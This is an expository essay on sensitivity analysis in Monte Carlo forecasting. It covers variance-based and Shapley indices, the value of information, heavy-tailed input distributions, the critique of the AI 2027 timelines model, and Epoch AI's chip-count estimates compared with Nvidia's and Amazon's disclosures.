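Both are easy to derive for the worked market. In units of its squared mean, each input has a variance of vᵢ = e^(σᵢ²) − 1. The average squares of independent factors multiply, so in the same units the variance of revenue is

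(1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)(1 + v₃) − 1 = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃ + v₁v₂v₃

This is the total of 1.902 from the discussion of Latin hypercube sampling. If the forecaster knows X₁, mean revenue is X₁ times the means of the other two inputs, and its variance is v₁. The first-order index is therefore vᵢ divided by 1.902. The products of two or three v's are interactions, effects that arise only when inputs vary together. The total-effect index counts every term that contains vᵢ. With σ² for the log variance of revenue, the two indices simplify to

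Sᵢ = (e^(σᵢ²) − 1) / (e^(σ²) − 1)

Tᵢ = (1 − e^(−σᵢ²)) / (1 − e^(−σ²))

On the logarithmic scale the formula is a sum, so there are no interactions and both indices equal σᵢ²/σ².

| Measure | Spend per buyer | Potential customers | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tornado bar | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $600 million |
| Rank correlation with revenue | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Either index, logarithm of revenue | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
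| First-order index, revenue in dollars | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total-effect index, revenue in dollars | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the forecast in dollars, the first-order indices add up to 0.75, and interactions account for the remaining 0.25 of the variance. The total-effect indices add up to 1.27 because they count each interaction once for every input involved. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that an input takes part in interactions if its total-effect index exceeds its first-order index.

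Most models have no such formulas, so the forecaster must estimate the indices from extra runs. The usual design starts with two independent tables of N draws. For each input, the program makes a new table by copying the first and replacing that input's column with the second table's. For example, the first draw listed for the worked market has revenue of $166 million with spend at $371. Replacing that spend with the second draw's $808 raises revenue to $362 million, a difference due to spend alone. Half the average squared difference, divided by the variance of revenue, estimates the total-effect index. The first-order index comes from comparing the new table with the second, since they share only that input's column.

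The Sobol design takes N(p + 2) runs for N draws and p inputs, according to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026). With 10,000 draws and three inputs, that is 50,000 runs. A simple formula finishes them almost at once, but a model that needs a minute per run would take about 35 days. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a screening method, due to Morris, that needs fewer runs, r(p + 1). It changes one input at a time, like a tornado chart, but from r starting points. With 30 inputs and 20 starting points, it needs 620 runs, compared with 320,000 for the Sobol design with 10,000 draws. It doesn't give shares of variance, but it can show which inputs are safe to ignore.

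### Why the scale changes the answer

Doubling the number of customers adds the same amount to the logarithm of revenue however much each customer spends, but the dollars it adds depend on that spending. Taking logarithms therefore removes the interactions. It also reduces the influence of the very large outcomes that account for much of the variance in dollars. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes that Sobol indices stay the same only under affine transformations of the result, such as converting dollars to euros.

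The log-scale and dollar-scale results differ more as uncertainty grows. If every σ in the example market doubled, the shares of variance on the log scale would still be two-thirds, a sixth and a sixth. On the dollar scale, the first-order index of spend would fall from 0.54 to 0.23, and interactions would account for 74% of the variance.

In *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a groundwater study, the same inputs were expected to matter on both scales. This holds for a product of independent log-normals, where the input with the largest σ always ranks first, but it can fail for a sum. For example, when the small sideline described earlier (median $40 million, σ = 2) is added to the main market from the worked example, the sideline accounts for 84% of the variance of the total in dollars. On the log scale, the main market contributes more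 than twice as much as the sideline, because the sideline is usually too small to matter.

The log scale is better for a forecaster who wants to know by what factor the forecast may be wrong. The dollar scale is better for a company whose gains and losses are proportional to revenue, although sensitivity indices calculated on that scale depend heavily on the least reliable part of the distribution.

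### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

Sobol indices are shares of variance only when the inputs are independent. The inputs are not independent in the earlier case, where the logarithms of share and spend have a correlation of −0.5. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives exact formulas for a sum of three normal inputs, two of them correlated. The worked market has this form on the log scale. The paper's numerical example uses standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, the same as the market's error factors measured in doublings.

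| Index for the logarithm of revenue | Customers | Share | Spend | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Total-effect | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Shapley effect | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1 |

Here, the share who buy has a first-order index of zero. A high share raises revenue but also tends to come with low spend, and the two effects cancel exactly. Knowing only the share therefore doesn't help predict revenue, although it does help once spend is known. With a correlation of +0.5, the first-order indices add up to 1.41 because the indices for share and spend each include some of the other's effect.

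Shapley effects apply a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the inputs are learned one after another, an input's Shapley effect is the further variance removed by learning it, averaged over every possible order. Learning the share removes nothing if it comes before spend and 0.19 of the variance if it comes after, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.09. Learning spend removes 0.56 before share and 0.75 after, which averages 0.66.

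Shapley effects always add up to 1 and are never negative. Owen (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommends them partly because earlier extensions of the variance decomposition can give negative values. But they take a lot of computation to estimate. Three inputs have six possible orders and ten have 3.6 million, so programs usually sample the orders at random. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 runs for a test function with only three inputs. They also tried replacing the function with a fast statistical approximation, which gave accurate effects when fitted to 200 runs but much less accurate ones when fitted to fewer.

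An input that the formula doesn't use can also have a Shapley effect above zero. Iooss and Prieur show that when the result is simply X₁, an input X₂ that has a correlation of ρ with X₁ gets a share of ρ²/2, which is 32% of the variance at a correlation of 0.8. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes another way to divide the variance that gives such an input no share.

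Ordinary Sobol indices work again if the forecaster rewrites the formula with independent inputs, as in the earlier version where doubling spend cuts the share who buy by 16%. In that version, spend accounts for 56% of the log variance, including its effect on the number of buyers. Customers account for 25%, and the independent part of the share who buy accounts for 19%.

### What better information is worth

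None of these measures accounts for how the company will use the forecast. Suppose it would keep 10 cents of every dollar of market revenue, and launching would cost $20 million a year. The launch is then profitable only if market revenue exceeds $200 million a year. Mean revenue is $681 million, so the expected profit is $48 million a year, and without more research the company should launch.

The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the truth before deciding. Here the gain comes only from cancelling launches that would lose money. In the draw with revenue of $166 million, the company would earn $16.6 million and spend $20 million, so knowing the truth would save $3.4 million. In a draw with revenue above $200 million, it would save nothing. Averaged over all draws, the saving is $2.0 million a year. The chance of a loss is 25%, but losses average only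 about $8 million when they occur, far less than the typical profit. *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) warns that such a probability alone can greatly overstate how sensitive a decision is.

The same calculation works for one input, using the mean profit for each of its possible values. If the company knew only the average spend, it would cancel the launch when spend was below about $420, and there is a 15% chance of that. To estimate this from the simulation, the forecaster can sort the draws by spend, divide them into groups and average the profit in each. The company would cancel the launch in the groups with negative averages.

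| What the company learns | Value per year, launch costs $20 million | Value per year, launch costs $68 million |
|---|---|---|
| Spend per buyer | $950,000 | $22 million |
| Potential customers | $8,000 | $11 million |
| Share who buy | $8,000 | $11 million |
| All three | $2.0 million | $27 million |

With the cheaper launch, information about spend is worth more than a hundred times as much as information about customers, although spend's share of the log variance is only four times as large. Learning the number of customers would change the decision only if there were fewer than 1.3 million, which is very unlikely. With the costlier launch, the expected profit is close to zero, so even a small update to either input can change the decision, and information about spend is worth only twice as much as information about customers. The revenue distribution and all its sensitivity indices are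 the same in both cases.

In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) make the same point about choosing between three Swiss sites for nuclear waste. A geological factor may strongly affect the chance that erosion exposes the waste without changing which site is best, while a weaker factor may change the choice. They recommend further study of the factors that could change the choice.

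These values can't simply be added across inputs. With the $20 million launch, learning customers and share together is worth about $155,000 a year, nearly ten times the sum of their separate values. Either input alone is rarely low enough to stop the launch, but disappointing results for both can be. A forecaster who dismissed each study separately could therefore miss a worthwhile combined study.

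The value of perfect information is also the most that real research could be worth. A study that halved the log standard deviation of spend would be worth about $490,000 a year, half as much as knowing spend exactly. Straub and colleagues advise leaving out uncertainty that no study could remove before the decision, such as whether there will be a recession in the forecast year. The company should average over it instead.

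For large models, Chávez and Henrion offer a shortcut that treats the difference in value between two options as normally distributed. It would work poorly here because a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the launch profit allows revenue far below zero, which raises the estimated value of perfect information from $2.0 million to $18 million.

### The AI 2027 dispute and the limits of varying inputs

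All these methods take the formula as given, which was one of the issues in a 2025 dispute over forecasts of AI progress. That April, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses human programmers. A supporting simulation estimated when this would happen. One version extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human needs to do them. It started from 15 minutes and drew most of its inputs from log-normal distributions. In 40 to 45% of simulated futures, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before.

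The blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed what this assumption does. If the first doubling takes T₀, all the later ones together take a finite time, because the series

T₀ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T₀ / (1 − 0.9) = 10T₀

converges. With the median first doubling of 4.5 months, AI can handle tasks of unlimited length after 45 months, whatever length it starts from. A Reddit user had changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, so the result was not completely insensitive, but the starting value had become 60 billion times smaller.

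Suppose the target is a task that takes a person 2,000 hours. Under the accelerating curve alone, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches the target in 33 months from 15 minutes and in 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the lower start adds more than 13 years. How much the starting value matters therefore depends on the curve. The simulation titotal criticised fixed both the starting value and the 10% at single numbers, so a sensitivity analysis of its random inputs would have given both an index of zero, although titotal considered the 10% one of the most influential numbers in the model.

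The forecasters replied, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that the test changed one input when it should have changed two. In their view, the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a much lower start should come with a much slower first doubling. This is a fair objection to the nanosecond test, and it shows why changing one input at a time misleads when inputs are linked. On their curve, a first doubling consistent with the lower start would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. But the reply doesn't establish that the curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same data almost equally well, and one predicted unlimited task lengths by 2030 while the other predicted tasks of a few months.

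The group stood by accelerating growth and said that it should have given this assumption more weight. It also accepted several corrections and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The corrections, along with some smaller fixes by the group, moved one forecaster's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. One correction, which accounted for nine months of that shift, fixed a bug in how the program calculated the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. titotal had run the equations backwards and found that they implied implausibly slow research in 2022. Drawing the inputs from wider distributions would not have exposed the bug, because every draw went through the same faulty code.

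In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The group attributed more of the change in its views to better equations than to new data. Replacing accelerating growth with exponential growth would have added another five years for Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. New evidence has also made the dates earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

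The worked market example has the same weakness. Its sensitivity indices divide up the variance that the formula produces, so they would still add up if the formula left out something important, such as a free rival product. A forecaster can include part of this uncertainty by writing a second formula and choosing between the two at random in each draw. Suppose the second formula starts from what firms already spend on similar software and gives a median of $1.6 billion, with the same σ of 1.03. If the two formulas are equally likely, the choice between them accounts for 31% of the log variance, which could not be found by analyzing the first formula alone. This method covers only the formulas that someone has thought of, so the forecaster should also run each one on past years and compare the results with what happened.

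## What happens when the input distributions are changed

The worked example uses a log-normal distribution for yearly spend per buyer, with a 5th percentile of $250 and a 95th percentile of $4,000. A forecaster who stated only this interval could have chosen many other distributions with the same percentiles. Replacing the log-normal with one of them, while keeping the customer and share inputs unchanged, shows how much the forecast depends on that choice.

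### One interval, five curves

All five distributions below have the same 90% interval for spend. The log-uniform is flat on the logarithmic scale and the uniform is flat on the ordinary one. The gamma, like the log-normal, is skewed and describes positive quantities, but it has a thinner upper tail.

| Distribution of spend | Median spend | Mean spend | 90% interval for revenue | Mean revenue | Chance of less than $200 million |
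|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | $1,000 | $1,426 | $73 million to $2.18 billion | $681 million | 25% |
| Log-uniform | $1,000 | $1,445 | $71 million to $2.26 billion | $690 million | 28% |
| Gamma | $1,337 | $1,628 | $77 million to $2.35 billion | $778 million | 19% |
| Uniform | $2,125 | $2,125 | $84 million to $2.8 billion | $1,015 million | 13% |
| Normal | $2,125 | $2,125 | $78 million to $2.7 billion | $1,015 million | 10% |

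For this input, the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matters far more than the choice between the two logarithmic distributions. The log-normal has a long upper tail and the log-uniform stops at $4,666, yet their mean revenues differ by only about 1%. Switching to a linear scale raises the mean by 49% and roughly halves the chance of missing the $200 million threshold. The normal distribution also gives spend a 3% chance of being negative.

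Replacing the log-normal with a normal moves the ends of the revenue interval by less than a third, so a reader who saw only the interval would hardly notice the change. But the expected profit from the $68 million launch considered earlier rises from close to zero to more than $33 million a year.

The forecaster's median of $1,000 rules out the last three rows, but it doesn't determine the mean. Suppose the forecaster spreads the probability evenly, on the ordinary scale, between $250 and $1,000 and again between $1,000 and $4,000, and keeps the log-normal's tails. All three percentiles still match the forecaster's, but mean spend is $1,717. Stating the median removes a little more than half of the gap in mean spend between the two scales.

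The gap between the means grows with the width of the interval. For an error factor of 1.2, a normal or uniform distribution has a mean 1% above the mean of a log-normal with the same interval. For a factor of 2, as with potential customers, the difference is 14%, and for a factor of 10 it is 90%. These differences compound when the inputs are multiplied. With linear-scale distributions for all three inputs, mean revenue in the example market would be 5 million × 12.5% × $2,125, or $1.33 billion, nearly twice the log-normal figure.

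### Matching the mean and the spread

Many models define an input by its mean and its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the output is a product of independent inputs, changing an input's distribution family while keeping its mean and CV changes the output's percentiles but not its mean or standard deviation. This is because the mean of the product depends only on the inputs' means, and its variance only on their means and variances. For example, any distribution of spend with a mean of $1,426 and a standard deviation of $1,451 leaves revenue with a mean of $681 million and a standard deviation of $940 million.

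A gamma distribution matches a given mean and CV when its shape parameter is 1/CV² and its scale parameter is mean × CV². For spend per buyer, the CV is 1.02 and the shape is 0.97. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1 or less is highest at zero, which is an odd assumption for the average spend of 400,000 businesses. The 90% interval for spend becomes $67 to $4,325, and the chance of missing $200 million rises from 25% to 33%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 16% of its probability below zero.

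In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulated whether companies profit from giving large language models to the analysts who handle their security alerts. They used gamma distributions for positive inputs, such as the number of alerts and the minutes of work per alert, and beta distributions for shares, such as the model's accuracy. They gave every uncertain input the same CV because they had no evidence about which inputs were more uncertain than others. They set this CV to 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% and ran 10,000 draws for each configuration.

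The results depended heavily on the spread of the inputs. In the conservative case, where analysts notice the model's mistakes late and redo the work, only the most accurate models reached an 80% chance of profit, and only with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 5% and one-off costs below about 10% of existing operating costs. With a CV of 25%, no model was reliably profitable.

Using a log-normal instead of a gamma would probably have mattered much less. For an input with a mean of 100 and a CV of 35%, the 90% interval is 50 to 164 with a gamma and 54 to 165 with a log-normal. Casoria and colleagues call a CV of 35% extreme, but the two narrowest inputs in the worked market have a CV of 44%. They also draw the effort per alert separately for nine combinations of task and severity. The average of nine equally important, independent inputs with a CV of 35% has a CV of only 12%, but a mistake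 in how a company measures effort would probably affect all nine. I would question the 35% CV and the separate draws before the choice of gamma.

Health economists follow much the same practice, usually giving costs a gamma or log-normal distribution and probabilities a beta. The cost input is typically an average per patient estimated from a sample, so its spread is a standard error and fairly small. The survey of 400 firms is comparable, with an average of $1,000 and a standard error of $150. A gamma with these values has a 90% interval of $767 to $1,259, and a log-normal has one of $774 to $1,264. The choice between them matters when the sample is small or the forecaster is guessing.

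### Changing only the tail

Even a forecaster who is sure of the log-normal up to $4,000 may doubt it beyond that point. To test this, keep the curve below $4,000 and give the top 5% a Pareto tail:

P(spend > s) = 0.05 × (s/4,000)^(−α)

The part below $4,000 contributes $1,125 to mean spend, and the tail contributes $200 × α/(α − 1).

| Tail of spend above $4,000 | Mean spend | Mean revenue | 99th percentile of revenue |
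|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | $1,426 | $681 million | $4.4 billion |
| Pareto, α = 3 | $1,425 | $681 million | $4.3 billion |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $1,525 | $729 million | $5.1 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $1,725 | $824 million | $6.2 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $3,325 | $1,588 million | $8.4 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1 | infinite | infinite | $9.6 billion |

With α = 3, the change is negligible. With α = 1.5, mean revenue rises by 21% and the 99th percentile by about 40%, but the 95th percentile by only about 6%. As α approaches 1, the value Axtell found for firm sizes, the mean rises steeply while the 99th percentile continues to rise slowly.

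Simulations with the heavier tails often underestimate the average. With α = 1.1, half of all runs of 10,000 draws contain no spend above $1.6 million, and those runs give an average that is 36% too low.

### How an uncertain σ makes the mean infinite

A forecaster can get an infinite mean without choosing a Pareto tail. This happens if the logarithm of spend follows the Student's t distribution used earlier to correct for having only six comparable software markets. That distribution is an average of normal distributions of many widths, some very wide.

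The proof that the mean is infinite takes a few lines. Write spend as median × e^(sT), where s is positive and T follows a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom (here ν is 5, one less than the number of markets). The mean is then

median × ∫ e^(st) f(t) dt

For large t, the density f(t) is at least c/t^(ν+1) for some positive constant c. The exponential e^(st) grows faster than any power of t, so the integrand e^(st)f(t) eventually stays above 1 and the integral is infinite. More data raise ν, but this holds for every ν, so no finite sample removes the problem.

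The simulation runs without a warning. For the six markets, s is 0.86, and a run of 10,000 draws usually gives a mean of a few thousand dollars. The largest draw is typically around $8 million per buyer. In a run of a million draws, the largest is typically around $9 trillion, which alone adds $9 million to the mean. The 5th and 95th percentiles still settle at their correct values.

Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, raised the problem for a standard theory of choice under risk, in which an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to someone with consumption C and risk aversion η. Geweke found that small changes in the distributions, or in what people know beforehand, can determine whether expected utility exists. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied the point to climate policy. If the logarithm of future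 consumption is normal with a known σ, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is the mean of a log-normal, which is finite. If people have to learn σ from data, the logarithm has a t distribution and the expected value is infinite. The same integral arises in revenue forecasts, where the extreme outcomes are booming markets with very high revenue instead of climate disasters with very low consumption.

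Taken literally, this means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce warming even slightly. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" avoids an infinite value by putting a floor under consumption, and shows that the expected value grows without limit as the floor drops towards zero. With η = 2, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption raises the value of an extra dollar at the floor from 10,000 to a million times its value today, and nobody knows which floor is right. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to their technical form.

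### Does a limit solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to cap the input. In the table, any draw above the limit is replaced by the limit. The second column uses the log-normal distribution recommended earlier for six markets, with its enlarged σ of 1.05.

| Highest spend allowed | Mean spend, log-normal | Mean spend, Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,740 | $1,780 |
| $100,000 | $1,760 | $2,040 |
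| $1 million | $1,760 | $2,470 |
| $10 million | $1,760 | $3,360 |
| $1 billion | $1,760 | $16,500 |
| None | $1,760 | infinite |

The last column shows Weitzman's objection to truncation. A cap makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on where the cap is.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) suggests a practical test, using the example of building codes for earthquakes. Planners first decide how far from a fault houses must be, considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. They then repeat the analysis with ever rarer earthquakes. If the safe distance levels off, the tail may matter, but there is a best policy. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there isn't one. In the table above,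 only the log-normal column levels off.

According to Nordhaus, the tail dominates strongly only if both the uncertain quantity and the value of an extra dollar have no upper limit, so a firm limit on either one removes the infinity. The paper also examines past economic collapses, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Declines of more than 15% had a Pareto tail with an exponent of 4.2, too thin to trigger the theorem, but for declines of more than 70% the exponent was only 2.4, with a margin of 0.75. Wars and depressions are also a weak guide to a level of warming that no society has experienced, and Weitzman expects a fat tail because of that lack of experience.

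*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) focuses on the value of an extra dollar, which may be enormous when people are close to starvation but is not infinite. It compares an exponential and a Pareto distribution for warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 20°C is 0.0045% for the exponential and 1.7% for the Pareto. With risk aversion of 2 and no limit on the value of an extra dollar, its expected value is 13 times today's for the exponential and infinite for the Pareto.

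Pindyck then stops the value from rising beyond some temperature. If that temperature is 10°C, the formulas give 12.6 for the exponential and 12.8 for the Pareto, so the two tails are almost equally alarming. With a limit of 5°C, the thin-tailed exponential gives the higher figure, 10.4 against 7.9 for the Pareto. This supports the paper's claim that a fat tail need not justify more spending on prevention. But with a limit of 15°C the Pareto figure is 17.0, more than twice its value at 5°C, so the limit removes the infinity but not the sensitivity that Weitzman complained of.

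Simulation data can't easily show which case applies. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates the tail exponent of the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide in three climate-economy models, and finds no support for the theorem in two of them. A similar test on the six software markets would be unreliable. An exponent above 1 indicates a finite mean, and the largest 1% of draws from the t distribution give an estimate of about 1.07, even though the distribution's mean is infinite. The estimate falls below 1, to about 0.72, only when the test is limited to the largest 0.1% of draws.

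A limit is much easier to defend for a market forecast than for the climate. Weitzman accepts one where strong prior knowledge restricts the total damage, as when a risk affects only a small part of someone's wealth. A forecaster knows roughly how much businesses spend on software, and their average spend on one product can't be $1 million a year. The limit has to come from such outside knowledge, because the draws contain no information about it. If any limit between $20,000 and $100,000 is reasonable, the mean for the six markets lies between $1,780 and $2,040. That range of about 15% is smaller than the difference between the two scales at the start.

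*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out that gambles with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms of expected utility theory, and favors bounding utility over banning the gambles. A company could do the same by deciding that revenue beyond some level makes no further difference, which in practice works like a cap on revenue.

Reporting only medians and percentiles avoids the problem and is the right choice when the question is whether the market will exceed $200 million. But a company that must compare expected profit with the cost of a launch needs the mean, because expected profit depends on it. Such a company should ask for both the mean and the cap used to calculate it. In the original worked example, capping revenue at $10 billion lowers the mean only from $681 million to $678 million.

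### The worst case among nearby distributions

Trying other distribution families one at a time may miss the one that gives the worst result. Glasserman and Xu (2014) instead search for the worst result among all distributions close to the chosen one. They measure closeness by relative entropy, ∫ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) dx, where p is the original density and q is the alternative. Relative entropy is zero when the two are identical. The forecaster sets the maximum relative entropy to allow, and the program finds the worst case within that limit by reweighting the existing draws.

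Take the 25.1% chance that the worked market misses $200 million. If p now stands for this chance and q for its value in the worst case at distance d, then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = d

Suppose the forecaster would accept any distribution no further from the original than a log-normal with the same σ and a median of $333 million instead of $400 million. That distance is 0.016, and the chance of a value below $200 million is then at most 33%. The program reaches this worst case by multiplying the weight of every draw below $200 million by 1.31 and the weight of every other draw by 0.89. Lowering the median to $333 million would raise the chance to 31%, so the bound is only slightly pessimistic.

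The worst case becomes much more pessimistic at larger distances. A forecaster who fears overconfidence might allow for a σ that is 1.5 times as large, a distance of 0.22. The worst case is then 56%, although widening σ by that factor gives only 33%. The worst-case distribution uses the whole permitted distance to raise this one probability, and there is no reason to expect real errors to do the same. Choosing the distance also takes as much judgement as choosing a cap.

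The method fails for the mean when inputs are log-normal. Moving a small probability ε to a revenue of M times the median adds about εM times the median to the mean, but only about ε(ln M)²/(2σ²) to the relative entropy. Since M grows far faster than (ln M)², the forecaster can raise the mean without limit by making M larger and ε smaller, while staying within the permitted relative entropy. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) describe this worst case as infinitely pessimistic. The usual alternative, a family of measures called polynomial divergences, is too restrictive for log-normal models because it rules out every power-law tail. The paper proposes a new measure that falls between the two. For a market forecast, it is simpler to apply relative entropy to a probability, or to a mean that already has a cap.

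## How simulated estimates have compared with disclosed figures

Changing the input distributions shows how much a forecast can move, but checking its accuracy requires a disclosed figure to compare it with. This comparison is possible for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI systems. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many each company has sold, and two of those companies have disclosed totals. The estimates describe the past, but Epoch AI makes them as a forecaster would, by multiplying and dividing uncertain numbers in a Monte Carlo simulation and reporting medians with 90% intervals.

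### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation, which amounts to

chips of one type = computing revenue × that type's share of revenue ÷ average price

Most of the evidence on shares comes from Nvidia's comments to investors, and the prices come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI publishes its code and input ranges, so a reader can retrace how a single figure was calculated.

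In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. Epoch AI assumes that hardware brings in 95 to 99% of computing revenue, and the midpoint of that range gives $10.7 billion of Blackwell hardware revenue. Reported prices were between $35,000 and $40,000 per chip. Epoch AI widened this range to $33,000 to $42,000, a choice it calls "somewhat unprincipled". A log-normal with that 90% interval has a median of $37,200 and a σ of only 0.073. Dividing the hardware revenue by the median price gives about 287,000 chips, and varying only the price gives a 90% interval of 254,000 to 323,000.

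Epoch AI then converts Nvidia's quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales. Of the 91 days in this quarter, 65 fell in 2024, so about 205,000 of the chips belong to the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 201,000, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000, which corresponds to a σ of 0.095. The price therefore accounts for about 60% of the log variance, and other inputs, such as Blackwell's share of revenue, account for the rest.

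### The two Nvidia checks

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation before Blackwell) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's table gives an interval for each quarter but not for these totals. The quarterly intervals can be combined by assuming either that errors in different quarters are independent, so they partly cancel, or that they all go in the same direction, so the ends of the intervals add up.

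| | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | 90% interval, independent errors | 90% interval, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 4.1 to 4.6 million | 3.6 to 5.1 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 2.4 to 2.7 million | 2.2 to 2.97 million |

An error in a price usually lasts for several quarters, so the last column is probably more accurate. The Hopper figure is inside that column's interval, and the Blackwell figure is just outside it, 18% above the estimate.

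Rounding could explain part of the Blackwell gap. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. If he rounded up from as little as 5.5 million, the true number of chips could be as low as 2.75 million, which is inside the wider interval. Epoch AI doubts this explanation because a chief executive is more likely to round sales down than up.

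The Hopper check isn't independent of Nvidia's disclosure, although it looks better. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a bug in the Nvidia code made it use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. With the bug fixed, the lower prices raised the estimated number of Hopper chips above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, partly because of the disclosure, and the total ended up almost where it had been. This adjustment was sensible, because a disclosure is better evidence than most press reports. But once a forecaster has adjusted an input to bring the result closer to a known answer, agreement with that answer is weak evidence that the rest of the model is right.

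Epoch AI's estimate of the number of Hopper chips is also only 8% above the disclosed figure because two larger discrepancies partly cancel. Huang put revenue from the 4 million chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates revenue at about $126 billion, or roughly $29,000 for each of its 4.3 million chips. Its revenue is 26% above the disclosed figure and its average price 17% above, and the number of chips is revenue divided by price. At $25,000 a chip, the same revenue would have meant 5 million chips. A forecaster who checks only the final result can't see that errors have cancelled. The $100 billion is also a round number, so the true discrepancies may be smaller.

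Epoch AI did not adjust the Blackwell prices to close the gap, so this check is the more informative one. Epoch AI suggests several causes, including that the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving about $9 billion, the revenue from 300,000 Hopper chips, to Blackwell would add about 220,000 Blackwell chips and close about half the gap. If prices alone explained the gap, the average Blackwell chip would have had to cost about $33,000, compared with about $39,000 in the model. A price of $33,000 is at the bottom of the range for the first Blackwell chips and well below the range of $38,000 to $49,000 for the improved version that followed. The gap seems more likely to come from both a wrong split between generations and somewhat lower prices than from either alone.

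### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI had no revenue figures from which to estimate how many there were. It relied mainly on evidence from two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Satellite images and statements from Amazon suggested that these held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million for all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It gave no interval, but wrote in a note in the table that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million.

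On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. The announcement also came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI considers error bars of about 10% reasonable for these ambiguities, but the first estimate was off by far more than that. In March, Epoch AI cut its total to 1.4 million.

The methodology page also contains a simulation based on the data-centre evidence:

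| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the Indiana site | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Chips at the Mississippi site | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 |
| Share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips at the two sites | | 70% to 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | | 60% to 90% |
| All Trainium2 chips | 1.9 million | 1.3 to 2.7 million |

The program adds the two sites and divides by both shares. Amazon's figure is inside the resulting interval, at about the 10th percentile. This is much better than the original result of 2.5 million. However, Epoch AI presents the model next to Amazon's figure and says the model doesn't fully incorporate it, so it is hard to treat the interval as a forecast made without knowing that figure.

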